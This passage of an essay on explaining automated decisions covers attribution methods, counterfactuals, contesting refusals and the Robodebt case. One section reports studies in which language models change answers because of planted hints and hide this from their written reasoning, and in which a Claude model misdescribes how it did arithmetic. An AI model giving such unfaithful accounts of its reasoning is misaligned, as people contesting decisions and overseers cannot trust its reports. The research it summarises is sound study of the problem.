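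Suppose an applicant has four years of credit history and all the other applicants have ten. Two banks both award 4 points for four years and 6 points for ten, so the applicant's share for credit history is −2 at either bank. At the first bank the points climb steadily from four years to ten, but at the second they fall to 3 at five years before climbing. Another year of history would therefore raise the applicant's score at the first bank and lower it at the second, even though the share is the same.

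The proof generalises this. Whatever a flexible model does with people like the applicant, it can treat people unlike the applicant in a way that produces any share at all. So for any method of reading the shares:

guaranteed chance of being right when raising an input helps + guaranteed chance of being right when it doesn't ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also achieves a total of 1.

This result concerns the worst case. It doesn't apply to a model as simple as the toy formula, and real networks may not behave as badly as the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and checked whether the shares correctly indicated if raising an input would raise the output. SHAP did little better than chance. LIME and other methods that use only inputs close to the applicant's could do better on simple tables of facts, but none did on images. They recommend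 deciding what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out.

Later work has found similar limits in other kinds of explanation. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour of the model that the decision alone did not. They proved that SHAP is uninformative about decision trees, which reach a result through a series of yes-or-no questions, unless their depth is limited. Rules with exceptions are also uninformative about trees of unlimited depth. If the bank truthfully says that it refuses 95% of applicants who earn under €35,000 and have missed a payment, such a tree could still treat any handful of them in any way, whereas a rule without exceptions settles every case it covers. This is a serious problem for law-based explanations of complex models, which usually have to rely on rules with exceptions.

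An uninformative explanation can still be true. Rerunning the network without the missed payment shows whether that payment decided this case, which is all that someone contesting the refusal needs to know. The theorems are mainly a problem for someone planning for next year, who needs to know about a case that hasn't happened yet.

Retraining a model can also change which inputs rank as most important when those inputs rise and fall together, as income and the ratio of debt to income do. A model can rely on either and predict about equally well. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a computer-checked proof that in such cases no ranking can at once match the model, stay the same after retraining and include every input. In their example, a lender trains the same kind of model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. Income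 ranks first about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

They suggest averaging the shares over at least 25 models and reporting ties. That would help a regulator who wants to know what matters in lending generally, and most of their results concern an input's importance across all applicants. But only one model refused this applicant, so a ranking faithful to that model is the right one for an appeal, even if the bank would have got a different ranking by training the model on another day.

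### A language model's own account

An employer that uses a language model could ask it why it rejected somebody, or send the applicant the reasoning it wrote before deciding, known as a chain of thought. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set a reasonable standard for such a text: it may leave out most of the computation, but it must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the answer. They argue that current models often fail to do this, and that people rely on the text anyway. They estimate that about 22% of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought made claims that depend on the reasoning being faithful.

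To test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful, researchers usually give the model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. When researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran this test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in about 39%.

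Newer results are better but vary widely between models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with public weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases. The rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models, and larger models weren't reliably better.

The same study put DeepSeek-R1 at 75%, nearly double Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a more generous definition of acknowledgement. Classifying the same texts a second way raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%. Barez and colleagues also mention other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. It would be unwise to quote any of these rates as a general measure of language models' faithfulness, but all fall far short of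 what a court would want from a witness.

For affected people, the differences between types of hint matter more than the averages. Models acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key 79% of the time, a professor's supposed opinion 54% of the time, and a reminder of their own supposed earlier answer 36% of the time. If an employer's instructions mention that a previous recruiter disliked a candidate, that remark looks more like the professor's opinion than the stolen key.

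A rough keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of the chains of thought and none of the answers. An employer that forwards only the answer could therefore leave out the real cause of a decision even when it appears in the chain of thought.

Models also give unfaithful reasoning when no hints have been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports this on standard test questions, and finds that models trained to reason at length are more faithful, but still not entirely so. Sometimes the unfaithfulness is visible in the written reasoning. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct 13 a few lines later without comment. Anyone who followed the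 written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

A chain of thought is more trustworthy when the model couldn't have reached the answer without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that earlier research found this pattern, and also found models that keep writing long after reaching an answer. A model may well need written steps to calculate a pension, but it can probably reject a CV without them, so a rejected job applicant probably has less reason to trust the model's written reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues could sometimes predict a model's choice before it had written any reasoning.

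Training may help models explain their decisions truthfully. *CRoS* (2026) describes a method that rewards models for reasoning that affects their answers. In one example, a planted hint made seven versions of a model change their answer from 1, which was correct, to 0. Most invented a justification, but the version trained with this method wrote that the next number should be 0 "to match the provided answer".

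### Tracing the steps inside

A model can also describe its own working wrongly when it has nothing to gain from doing so. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked a Claude model to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The shoppers who explained their choice of stockings made a similar mistake, giving a plausible account of how people choose.

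The researchers could tell the difference because they could follow the model's computation, using a method described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). A single artificial neuron usually has several unrelated roles, so examining neurons one by one explains little. The researchers therefore trained a stand-in model that approximately reproduces the original's internal activity using 30 million "features", many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others, removed the weak connections and grouped the features that seemed to have the same role.

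The researchers used a stand-in for the model to form a hypothesis, which they then tested on the original. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the trace ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good causal evidence that the model used the intermediate step. The same approach can show whether a written chain of thought reflects the model's actual reasoning. When a Claude model worked out the square root of 0.64, the steps it wrote matched its internal steps.

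Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it revealed only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The stand-in leaves some of the model's activity unexplained, and it doesn't explain how the model moves information between words. Understanding the trace of a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours.

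More recent tools are quicker, but it is unclear how much they explain. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three that translate a model's internal activity into words or named features. They gave another AI system a transcript of odd behaviour and asked it to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. That system did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools usually picked up both what had been edited and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. One tool's output included such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that had changed the behaviour.

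This doesn't show whether methods like the Texas experiment, which change a model's internal activity, work. The researchers excluded such methods because a system that could intervene might run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

### Editing the input and running it again

Karvonen and colleagues found the right answers for their test without looking inside the models. They ran each prompt 30 times, changed one thing and ran it another 30 times. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two numbers in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30. An investigation took 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about $1 to $2, and an AI system did most of the work.

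Suppose a rejected job applicant sues, and the court wants to know whether a two-year employment gap was responsible. A trace of the model's internal steps would give the court a simplified picture of a stand-in for the model, with an unexplained remainder that could include another cause. The employer's expert could easily challenge it. Rerunning the application with and without the gap would provide much better evidence. If the model rejects it in 27 of 30 runs with the gap and 6 of 30 without, the gap clearly matters. The other side can repeat the experiment if the employer has kept the exact instructions and the same version of the model.

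The court would still have to accept some uncertainty. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so 6 rejections in 30 runs leave a one in five chance that the applicant would have been rejected anyway. The experiment also doesn't show why the model counts the gap against people, and it tests only the causes that somebody thought of. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the explanations written up from their own experiments as ground truth, because many are probably partly wrong or miss something important.

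### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models after the fact and, where the stakes are high, use models they can read. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) summarises the complaint that explanations added afterwards are unstable, often unfaithful, and do not guarantee accountability. A readable model, which is its own explanation, might be a points formula like the toy bank's, a short decision tree, or a sum of separate curves, one for each fact about the applicant.

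A model's simplicity matters more than its form. Günther and colleagues found that a single set of SHAP values is uninformative even about a model that just adds up separate curves, if the curves can zigzag without limit. A bank that wants applicants to understand its curves has to keep them smooth, or at least publish them.

Krishna and colleagues repeat the usual objection to readable models, which is that complex ones such as deep networks are often more accurate. Rudin disputes that accuracy has to be traded for readability, particularly when the data are tables of meaningful facts such as income and missed payments. The American risk tool mentioned earlier fits Rudin's view, because a rule using only age and previous convictions predicted the tool's results, and so could hardly have been much less accurate. The instability that Caraker and colleagues found is also mildly encouraging,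 since if many different models fit the same records about equally well, a simple one may well be among them.

None of this gives a general figure for lending, and the loss probably varies from one set of records to another. A bank can measure its own loss by training both kinds of model on the same past loans and testing them on loans that neither has seen. Suppose that, as before, the bank earns €1,000 on a repaid loan and loses €9,000 on a default. If 50 of 1,000 borrowers approved by the network default, and 55 of 1,000 approved by a points formula, the formula costs the bank an extra 5 × €10,000 = €50,000, or €50 a loan. Whether explanations that are certain to be true are worth that much is a policy question, but a definite one. A bank can't claim that it needs a black-box model until it has made this comparison.

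The same choice isn't available with language models because, as Leonelli points out, nobody can replace one with a decision tree. Researchers have built small language models whose internal connections are sparse enough to follow, but these perform worse than ordinary ones, and Barez and colleagues say that matching ordinary performance would take sparse models too large to be practical today.

Leonelli instead proposes dividing the work between a language model and a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how facts bear on one another with a probability attached to each link. For a benefit claim, the language model would read the documents and fill in facts such as employment status, income and residency, and the network would be used to reason from them. Experts would draw up the network in advance, and a claimant could challenge a particular fact or link. Extracting facts from documents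 is the weak point, and Leonelli describes it as unsolved. But a claimant can spot that the system has wrongly recorded them as employed far more easily than they can find a fault in a language model's reasoning.

### Which explanations are available

Taylor left open whether people can reliably identify difference makers in complex systems. Deployers can do so for scoring models, as long as they rerun the model itself and don't rely on an imitation of it. Only simple models can be explained completely in a way that a person could follow.

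| System | What made the difference | Each input's share | The general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points formula or short decision tree | Exact | Exact, for a stated comparison group | The whole rule |
| Scoring network | Exact for each edit tested | Exact in principle, but a poor guide to what to change | Approximate, with exceptions |
| Language model | A change in how often it rejects the application | Rarely meaningful for a long text | None that anyone can state; its written reasoning suggests causes to test |
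| Language model that fills in facts for a written rule | Exact for the rule | Depends on the rule | The whole rule, but not how the model read the documents |

Finding a cause that nobody suspects is harder. A file with 300 entries allows 300 single edits but 44,850 pairs of edits, and a combination of shopping habits and phone settings might involve three or four entries at once. A bank can run a small scoring model 44,850 times overnight, but a language model that needs 30 runs for each edit would take more than 1.3 million runs to test every pair for one applicant.

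## What an explanation lets the affected person do

Suppose the bank skips the exhaustive search, reruns its model once, and truthfully tells the applicant that the missed payment made the difference. An applicant who accepts the refusal will want to use this explanation for recourse, which means changing their own circumstances to get a better result next time. An applicant who thinks the bank was wrong will want to use it to contest the refusal, which means arguing that the bank should overturn it.

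People need different facts to seek recourse than to contest a decision. An applicant seeking recourse needs to know what they can change, and they can't undo a missed payment. But if the bank counted a missed payment that never happened, the applicant most needs to know that, and advice to earn more would hide the mistake. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* adds a third aim, understanding the decision, and proposes counterfactual explanations to serve all three.

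### Searching for the nearest approval

With the toy formula, anyone can work out the three single changes that would reverse the refusal. With a network, a computer has to search for such changes. Training adjusts a network's weights to fit fixed records. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell do the reverse: they hold the weights fixed and adjust the applicant's data, looking for the altered data *x*′ that make this total as small as possible:

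λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the applicant's real data, *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for the altered data, and *y*′ is the score the applicant needs, which is 10 at the toy bank. The first part of the total is a penalty for missing that score. The second part, *d*, measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The program keeps raising λ, the weight on the penalty, until *f*(*x*′) is close enough to *y*′.

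Euros and years have no common scale, so the method divides each change by the typical spread of that input, and adds up the results:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = sum over all inputs of (size of the change ÷ typical spread)

The typical spread is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between applicants' values and the median value. Suppose it is €10,000 for income, four years for credit history and one for missed payments.

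| Route to 10 points | Change needed | Typical spread | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| More income | €15,000 | €10,000 | 1.5 |
| Longer credit history | 3 years | 4 years | 0.75 |
| Fewer missed payments | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest change that would lead to approval is three more years of history. The program would return 2.875 more years with λ at 1 and 2.9875 with λ at 10, so its answer approaches three as λ rises. Measuring distance this way also favours changes to only a few inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

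Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell tried the method on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance test scores. With a cruder measure of distance, the search gave some absurd answers, such as raising a student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 or setting race to −1. Restricting race to its two recorded values and dividing each variable's change by its typical spread fixed this. The search then found that one Black student would have had an average predicted grade if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the test.

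This is good evidence that the network's prediction for that student depended on race. For white students the search never changed race, but this doesn't show that race was irrelevant to their predictions, because a counterfactual includes only some of the inputs a result depends on.

### What the applicant can change

The smallest change in the data that would lead to approval may be hard for the applicant to make. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that a change to an input need not match anything a person can do, and that the typical spread of an input is a poor guide to how hard it would be for them to change. An applicant with an offer of a €45,000 job could have the extra income within weeks, but building three years of credit history would take three years.

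The spread also depends on who else applied. Suppose another bank uses the same formula, but the typical spread among its applicants is €25,000 for income and two years for credit history. The distances become 0.6 for income and 1.5 for credit history, so this bank would advise the same person to earn more.

The same change can be harder for one person than for another, as it was for the applicant caring for a sick parent. To choose the best advice, a bank would need to know about each applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the bank would have to intrude on people's privacy to respect their freedom to plan.

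Changing one factor can also change another. Suppose the bank counts years in the current job instead of years of credit history, and the applicant has been in the same job for four years. The bank truthfully says that an income of €45,000 would have been enough, so the applicant takes a new job that pays exactly that. Their income now earns 9 points, but their years in the job fall to zero, so they score 9 + 0 − 3 = 6, worse than before. If they had stayed for two more years and got a €5,000 raise, they would have scored 7 + 6 − 3 = 10. The bank's statement was true only if everything else stayed the same, and the applicant may not have known that the bank counted years in the job.

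Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell admit that their method treats inputs as independent of one another. They defend this partly because people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data, and such errors often are independent. If a clerk mistypes an applicant's income, for example, the applicant's recorded length of employment is unaffected. The assumption is therefore better suited to contesting a decision than to recourse.

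Someone who follows the advice may also have other goals. A person who wants to change jobs for better health insurance would be unwise to stay only because a lender rewards long employment. A loan decision also involves an interest rate, so the bank could explain how to qualify for an expensive loan, which earns it more, and leave out how to qualify for a cheap one.

Barocas and colleagues also warn that advice about the easiest changes can hide the reasons for a refusal. If a decision depended mostly on race, a counterfactual that mentions only income could lead the applicant to believe that the result was within their control. The applicant needs to contest the refusal, but good advice about how to get approved makes that less likely.

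### An error nearby

For a long time, researchers worked out the mathematics of recourse much more thoroughly than that of contesting decisions. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) try to correct this in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They start by defining what makes a decision wrong, using the deployer's own standards.

The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't see the future, so it lends to people whose chance of repaying, given certain facts about them, is above a threshold such as 90%. It doesn't know anyone's true chance either, so it relies on a network's estimate and on whatever its files contain:

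- Correct decision, given the facts: lend if the true chance of repayment is above 90%.
- Actual decision: lend if the network's estimate, based on the recorded facts, is above 90%.

If these two decisions differ, Freiesleben and colleagues call the actual decision epistemically contestable. If the bank refuses someone who would in fact have repaid, they call the refusal normatively contestable, whatever the facts in the file suggested. They set aside whether the 90% threshold is fair and whether the data reflect past discrimination. They use the bank's own standards because most disputes never reach a court, and a bank can't easily dismiss an argument based on its own rules.

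Selbst and Barocas, among others, suggested that explanations help people contest decisions by exposing rules that offend common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found an example in data on 1,000 German borrowers. A decision tree rejected a request to borrow 1,344 but would have approved one for 1,382. Asking for more money hardly makes a borrower safer, so most people who received this explanation would feel sure the refusal was a mistake.

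They prove that a refusal isn't necessarily wrong just because an almost identical application was approved. The two applications should get the same answer, so at least one answer is wrong, but it may be the approval. Suppose a lender approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, and its faulty model doubles every chance below 50%. An applicant with a true chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40% and is refused. A very similar applicant with a true chance of 26% gets an estimate of 52% and a loan. The lender was right to refuse the first applicant and should have refused the second as well.

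The same limit applies to two other common methods. LIME, the feature attribution method described earlier, might show that a model counts a larger loan request in an applicant's favour. This proves only that at least one of the model's estimates for similar applicants is inaccurate, and all its decisions about them could still be correct. A method called Anchors looks for conditions that almost guarantee the same result for similar applicants, such as a loan of more than 31 months together with a weak current account. If it is common sense that people with good savings should get such loans, the conflict shows that some decision about a similar applicant is wrong, but not which one. Common sense can also be mistaken, since a lender that approves an 18-year-old and refuses an otherwise identical 17-year-old may be obeying the law.

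An odd explanation can be useful evidence, even though the proof shows that it doesn't settle a case. If one of two nearly identical applicants must have got the wrong answer, the refusal deserves a closer look than most. An oddity can also count against the whole model. The German decision tree was right about 68% of the applicants it was tested on, while approving everybody would have been right about 70% of the time.

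### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

The simplest evidence is a mistake in the file. If the applicant can prove that the missed payment belongs to somebody else, and the network approves the corrected application, the bank has to change its decision or deny that its network works. To make this possible, Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to see the data used about them and try a limited number of alternative inputs on the model.

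Evidence that the model never considered can also overturn a decision. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts of an essay. A loan applicant could point to the payment company's computer failure. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that taking more evidence into account never makes decisions worse on average, provided the decision-maker weighs it correctly. That condition is hard to meet, because the bank has no model that includes computer failures. The applicant has to argue that the new fact raises their chance of repaying enough to change the decision, and a person at the bank has to judge the argument.

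They also propose a less familiar kind of evidence, which is disagreement among equally good models. As described earlier, a bank can retrain a model on the same records and get many versions that predict about equally well. Suppose it trains 100 networks this way, and 60 refuse this applicant while 40 approve. If the right answer is to approve, 60 networks are wrong, and if it is to refuse, 40 are wrong. A network picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant:

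chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)

Freiesleben and colleagues think this can be enough to justify reversing a decision, but that seems too strong. The 40% is the chance that the bank's procedure goes wrong for this applicant, before anyone knows which network the bank picked. It isn't the chance that the refusal is wrong. If refusing is right, the bank picked one of the 60 networks that got it right. The disagreement shows that the bank had weak grounds for its decision. That is a good reason for a person to decide the case again, but it doesn't show that the applicant should get the loan.

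They argue that EU residents may already have rights to all this evidence. The argument is most plausible for new facts, because the GDPR gives people a right to express their view. It is less plausible for disagreement among models, where it rests partly on a non-binding recital under which organisations should minimise the risk of errors.

### Evidence that should trigger a review

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) require only evidence strong enough to start a review, not evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. Both the 1,382 loan and the 60-to-40 split among the networks would probably meet this standard. It seems better for someone outside the bank, who can rarely prove a mistake before a review.

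Huang and Grote also cover discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out. In such cases a single counterfactual can be enough. In one of their examples, an employer truthfully tells Kenji, a rejected candidate, that one more year of experience would have got him the job. He would also have got the job if he were white. They argue that he may rely on the second statement even if the first describes a smaller change. He could not use the second statement for recourse, and a search for the nearest change might never have found it.

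Employers rejected Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, after a personality test. It would have been useful for him to learn that a better result would have got him an interview, but to have a case he would still have had to show that his disorder caused the low score and didn't affect his work. Another candidate with the same illness and worse references might receive the same explanation and have no case.

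A complete check for discrimination takes many counterfactuals, because changing one characteristic at a time can miss it. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Three such characteristics give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

Counterfactuals can also help people show that a model doesn't fit their case. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would have rated his risk lower if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets are often low in iron, which can cause fatigue, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in their example leaves him with too much iron. His diagnosis is the kind of new evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues say can overturn a decision. Without the counterfactual,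 he might not have known that his diagnosis was relevant.

Huang and Grote think it is easier to find mistakes in the data by showing people their records and asking whether they are correct than by giving them a counterfactual. If a bank has recorded an applicant's debts wrongly, a counterfactual reveals this only if it happens to mention debt. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell favor counterfactuals for this purpose, because without one a person may have to check tens of thousands of entries without knowing which ones mattered. The better approach depends on the length of the file, as with the three-entry and 300-entry loan files compared earlier.

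Although their definitions differ, the two 2026 papers both argue that methods designed for recourse don't carry over to contesting a decision, and that one counterfactual chosen by the deployer is usually not enough. Both also recommend letting people see their own data and query the model themselves. This matters because a bank that expects a dispute has a motive to choose the true statement that is least useful to the applicant.

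Huang and Grote accept that the number of questions must be limited, since enough answers would let somebody reconstruct the model or infer private information. Barocas and colleagues had noted the same conflict between giving useful explanations and keeping models secret. People who can ask only a few questions need to know which ones are worth asking, so Huang and Grote, like Vredenburgh, recommend giving them caseworkers with legal and technical knowledge. Relying on caseworkers removes much of the appeal of counterfactuals as a cheap and automatic way to explain decisions.

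Neither paper measures how often people ask for explanations, or how often they overturn a decision after getting one. Such figures are scarce, and a raw success rate would not show how much explanations help, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A lender could learn much more by randomly giving half of its refused applicants an explanation of the deciding factors and the other half a plain refusal. It could then count how many in each group appealed, how many won, and how many qualified within three years. Until somebody does this, the best evidence comes from real cases.

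### Robodebt

The programme for detecting overpaid benefits in Vredenburgh's Australian example became known as Robodebt. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used it to demand A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

The system compared the income people reported while on benefits with the income their employers declared for tax. According to a passage of the official inquiry's report, reproduced on the blog barnoldlaw (2023), the government then asked people to explain any discrepancy. If they didn't reply, didn't explain it, or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period under review.

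Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year and nothing for the other half, and their employer reported only the year's total of A$26,000. The system would spread this over 26 fortnights and treat the person as having earned A$1,000 in each, including those when they were out of work. It would then calculate that they had received benefits they weren't entitled to, even though they had reported their income correctly and owed nothing.

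The central calculation was a single division, so people could have seen the mistake without understanding a neural network. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the inquiry described a set of fixed business rules and called the system "extremely rigid". The letters did not explain the basis of the debts, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*. If they had stated that the government assumed an income of A$1,000 in each of those fortnights, anyone who clearly remembered being unemployed then could have spotted the error.

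Other kinds of explanation would have helped much less. A counterfactual such as "if your employer had declared less income, you would have no debt" is true, but it makes the debt sound deserved. Showing people the employer's figure would not have been enough either, because A$26,000 was correct, and anyone who truthfully confirmed it would have triggered the averaging. The mistake was averaging the yearly total across fortnights, so people needed to know that rule.

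A good explanation would have shown the people affected what to dispute, but they would still have had to prove what they had earned and when. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed payslips that were several years old.

Secrecy doesn't fully explain why the scheme lasted so long, because its method soon became public. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Peter Whiteford, a professor of public policy, warned about the income averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

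Some people did contest their debts and win. In 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, found that the government could not legally enforce such debts. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of the department's internal reviews admitted never reading that decision. The department rejected the tribunal's reasoning and kept averaging. It could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, but the rulings would then have become public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the inquiry found that not appealing shielded the government from bad publicity.

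Official scrutiny didn't end the scheme either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended improvements in April 2017, and two months later a Senate committee questioned the scheme's legality and recommended putting it on hold, according to a timeline by Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. Both bodies could only make recommendations, and these events don't settle whether a proper audit of results would have stopped the scheme sooner.

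Lawyers had more success in a court whose rulings the government could not ignore. Victoria Legal Aid challenged a debt on behalf of Madeleine Masterton in February 2019, and then represented Deanna Amato. In November 2019, with Amato's case before the Federal Court, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. The court later found the scheme unlawful. As in CK's dispute with Dun & Bradstreet, the change came through determined claimants, after the tribunal's rulings and several years of public criticism had failed to bring it about.

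Robodebt therefore supports both sides of the argument about explanation rights. Clear letters could have spared many people debts they didn't owe by helping them contest the claims, which is the kind of informed self-advocacy Vredenburgh wants to protect. But even when people win their cases, a department can ignore the rulings and keep sending the same letter to everyone else.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made recommendations about both problems. It called for plain-language explanations of automated decisions on government websites, a clear path to review, and published rules that independent experts could check. It also called for a body with the power to audit automated systems, and a way to bring important tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials and the public. The government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle, according to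 its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. But Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* pointed out that when the inquiry reported, welfare debt letters still gave little information about how or why a person owed money.

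## Whether checking outcomes can replace explaining decisions

Better letters would have helped people who read them, understood them and wrote back. An auditor who compared a few hundred Robodebt demands with people's payslips could have found the same mistake for everybody at once, without waiting for a complaint. Taylor and several other critics of explanation rights would rely mainly on such outcome audits, which check a system by its results over many cases.

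### The argument from medicine

The most persuasive case for trusting results comes from medicine. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, traces it to writers including the philosopher Alex London, who argued in 2019 that tested accuracy should matter more than explanation when doctors choose an AI system. It would have been cruel to withhold aspirin or lithium until somebody could explain how they worked. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

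Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. The theory was easy to understand, but clinical trials showed it was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were getting cancer at a higher rate than the comparison group.

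London also argues that doctors often can't say what their judgement is based on, as Zerilli and colleagues argued about officials. Researchers can at least test a computer system on thousands of cases. If the more accurate of two systems is harder to explain, choosing the other means more patients get a wrong diagnosis. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

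He would restrict each system to the tasks it has been tested on, require trials comparing it with ordinary care, and have hospitals keep checking it as conditions change. He doesn't want hospitals to buy a system just because it has a high accuracy figure.

The argument is strong for diagnosis but weaker for lending. A patient and a doctor both want an accurate answer, whereas a refused applicant and the bank want different things. A bank can also retrain its network overnight, so past results are a less reliable guide to it than to aspirin, which works the same way every year.

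A bank also has trouble measuring its own accuracy. It learns whether the people it approved repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. To find out, it would have to lend to some of them. At the figures used earlier, a loan to someone with an 84% chance of repaying loses €600 on average, so a test on 100 such applicants would cost about €60,000. Without such a test, the bank knows least about its mistakes in refusing people, who are also the applicants most likely to complain.

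### The algorithm that mistook cost for illness

A case from American health care shows what auditors can do with good data. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score without using race as an input, and the hospital automatically put forward those in the top 3%.

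The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, the Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, about 26% more than the white patients' 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected, but would have made up 46.5% if equally sick patients had had an equal chance of selection.

The comparison showed that something was wrong, but not why. The cause was that the developers had trained the algorithm to predict what each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be. On average, the American health care system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care.

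To see how this produces the disparity, suppose hospitals spend $2,000 a year on each of a white patient's conditions and $1,600 on each of a Black patient's. An algorithm that predicts this spending perfectly and selects everyone expected to cost at least $8,000 will select white patients with four conditions, but Black patients only if they have at least five.

Once the researchers knew the cause, they could test a remedy. They trained models on the same records and changed only what the models had to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the models predicted cost, and 26.7% when they predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the algorithm's maker, the researchers found that predicting a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

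Buijsman describes Krishnan's argument that people can find and correct discrimination without an explainable model, because the distribution of outcomes is enough to reveal it and technical methods can reduce it. The hospital case supports much of this argument, since nobody had to interpret the algorithm's weights or explain any one patient's score. An explanation of a single score might well have raised no concern, because low past spending is a sensible reason to predict low future spending.

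But somebody first had to choose which outcome to check. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same medical costs, so an auditor who compared scores with costs would have passed the algorithm. Illness was the better measure because the programme existed to help sick people. Choosing illness over cost required a judgement about what justifies a decision, which the auditors couldn't get from the data.

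Knowing the cause also led to a better correction. A hospital that knew only about the disparity could have raised every Black patient's score until the rates matched. But any other patients who had trouble getting care, such as those in remote areas, would still have had scores that were too low. Changing the target would probably help them too.

London can reply that this algorithm broke his rule, because its makers built it to predict spending and hospitals used it to judge need. That seems right, but his safeguard then depends on a modest kind of explanation, because whoever tests a system has to know what it was trained to predict. A law could require deployers to disclose that in one sentence, even for a network whose workings nobody can follow.

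### New York City's audit law

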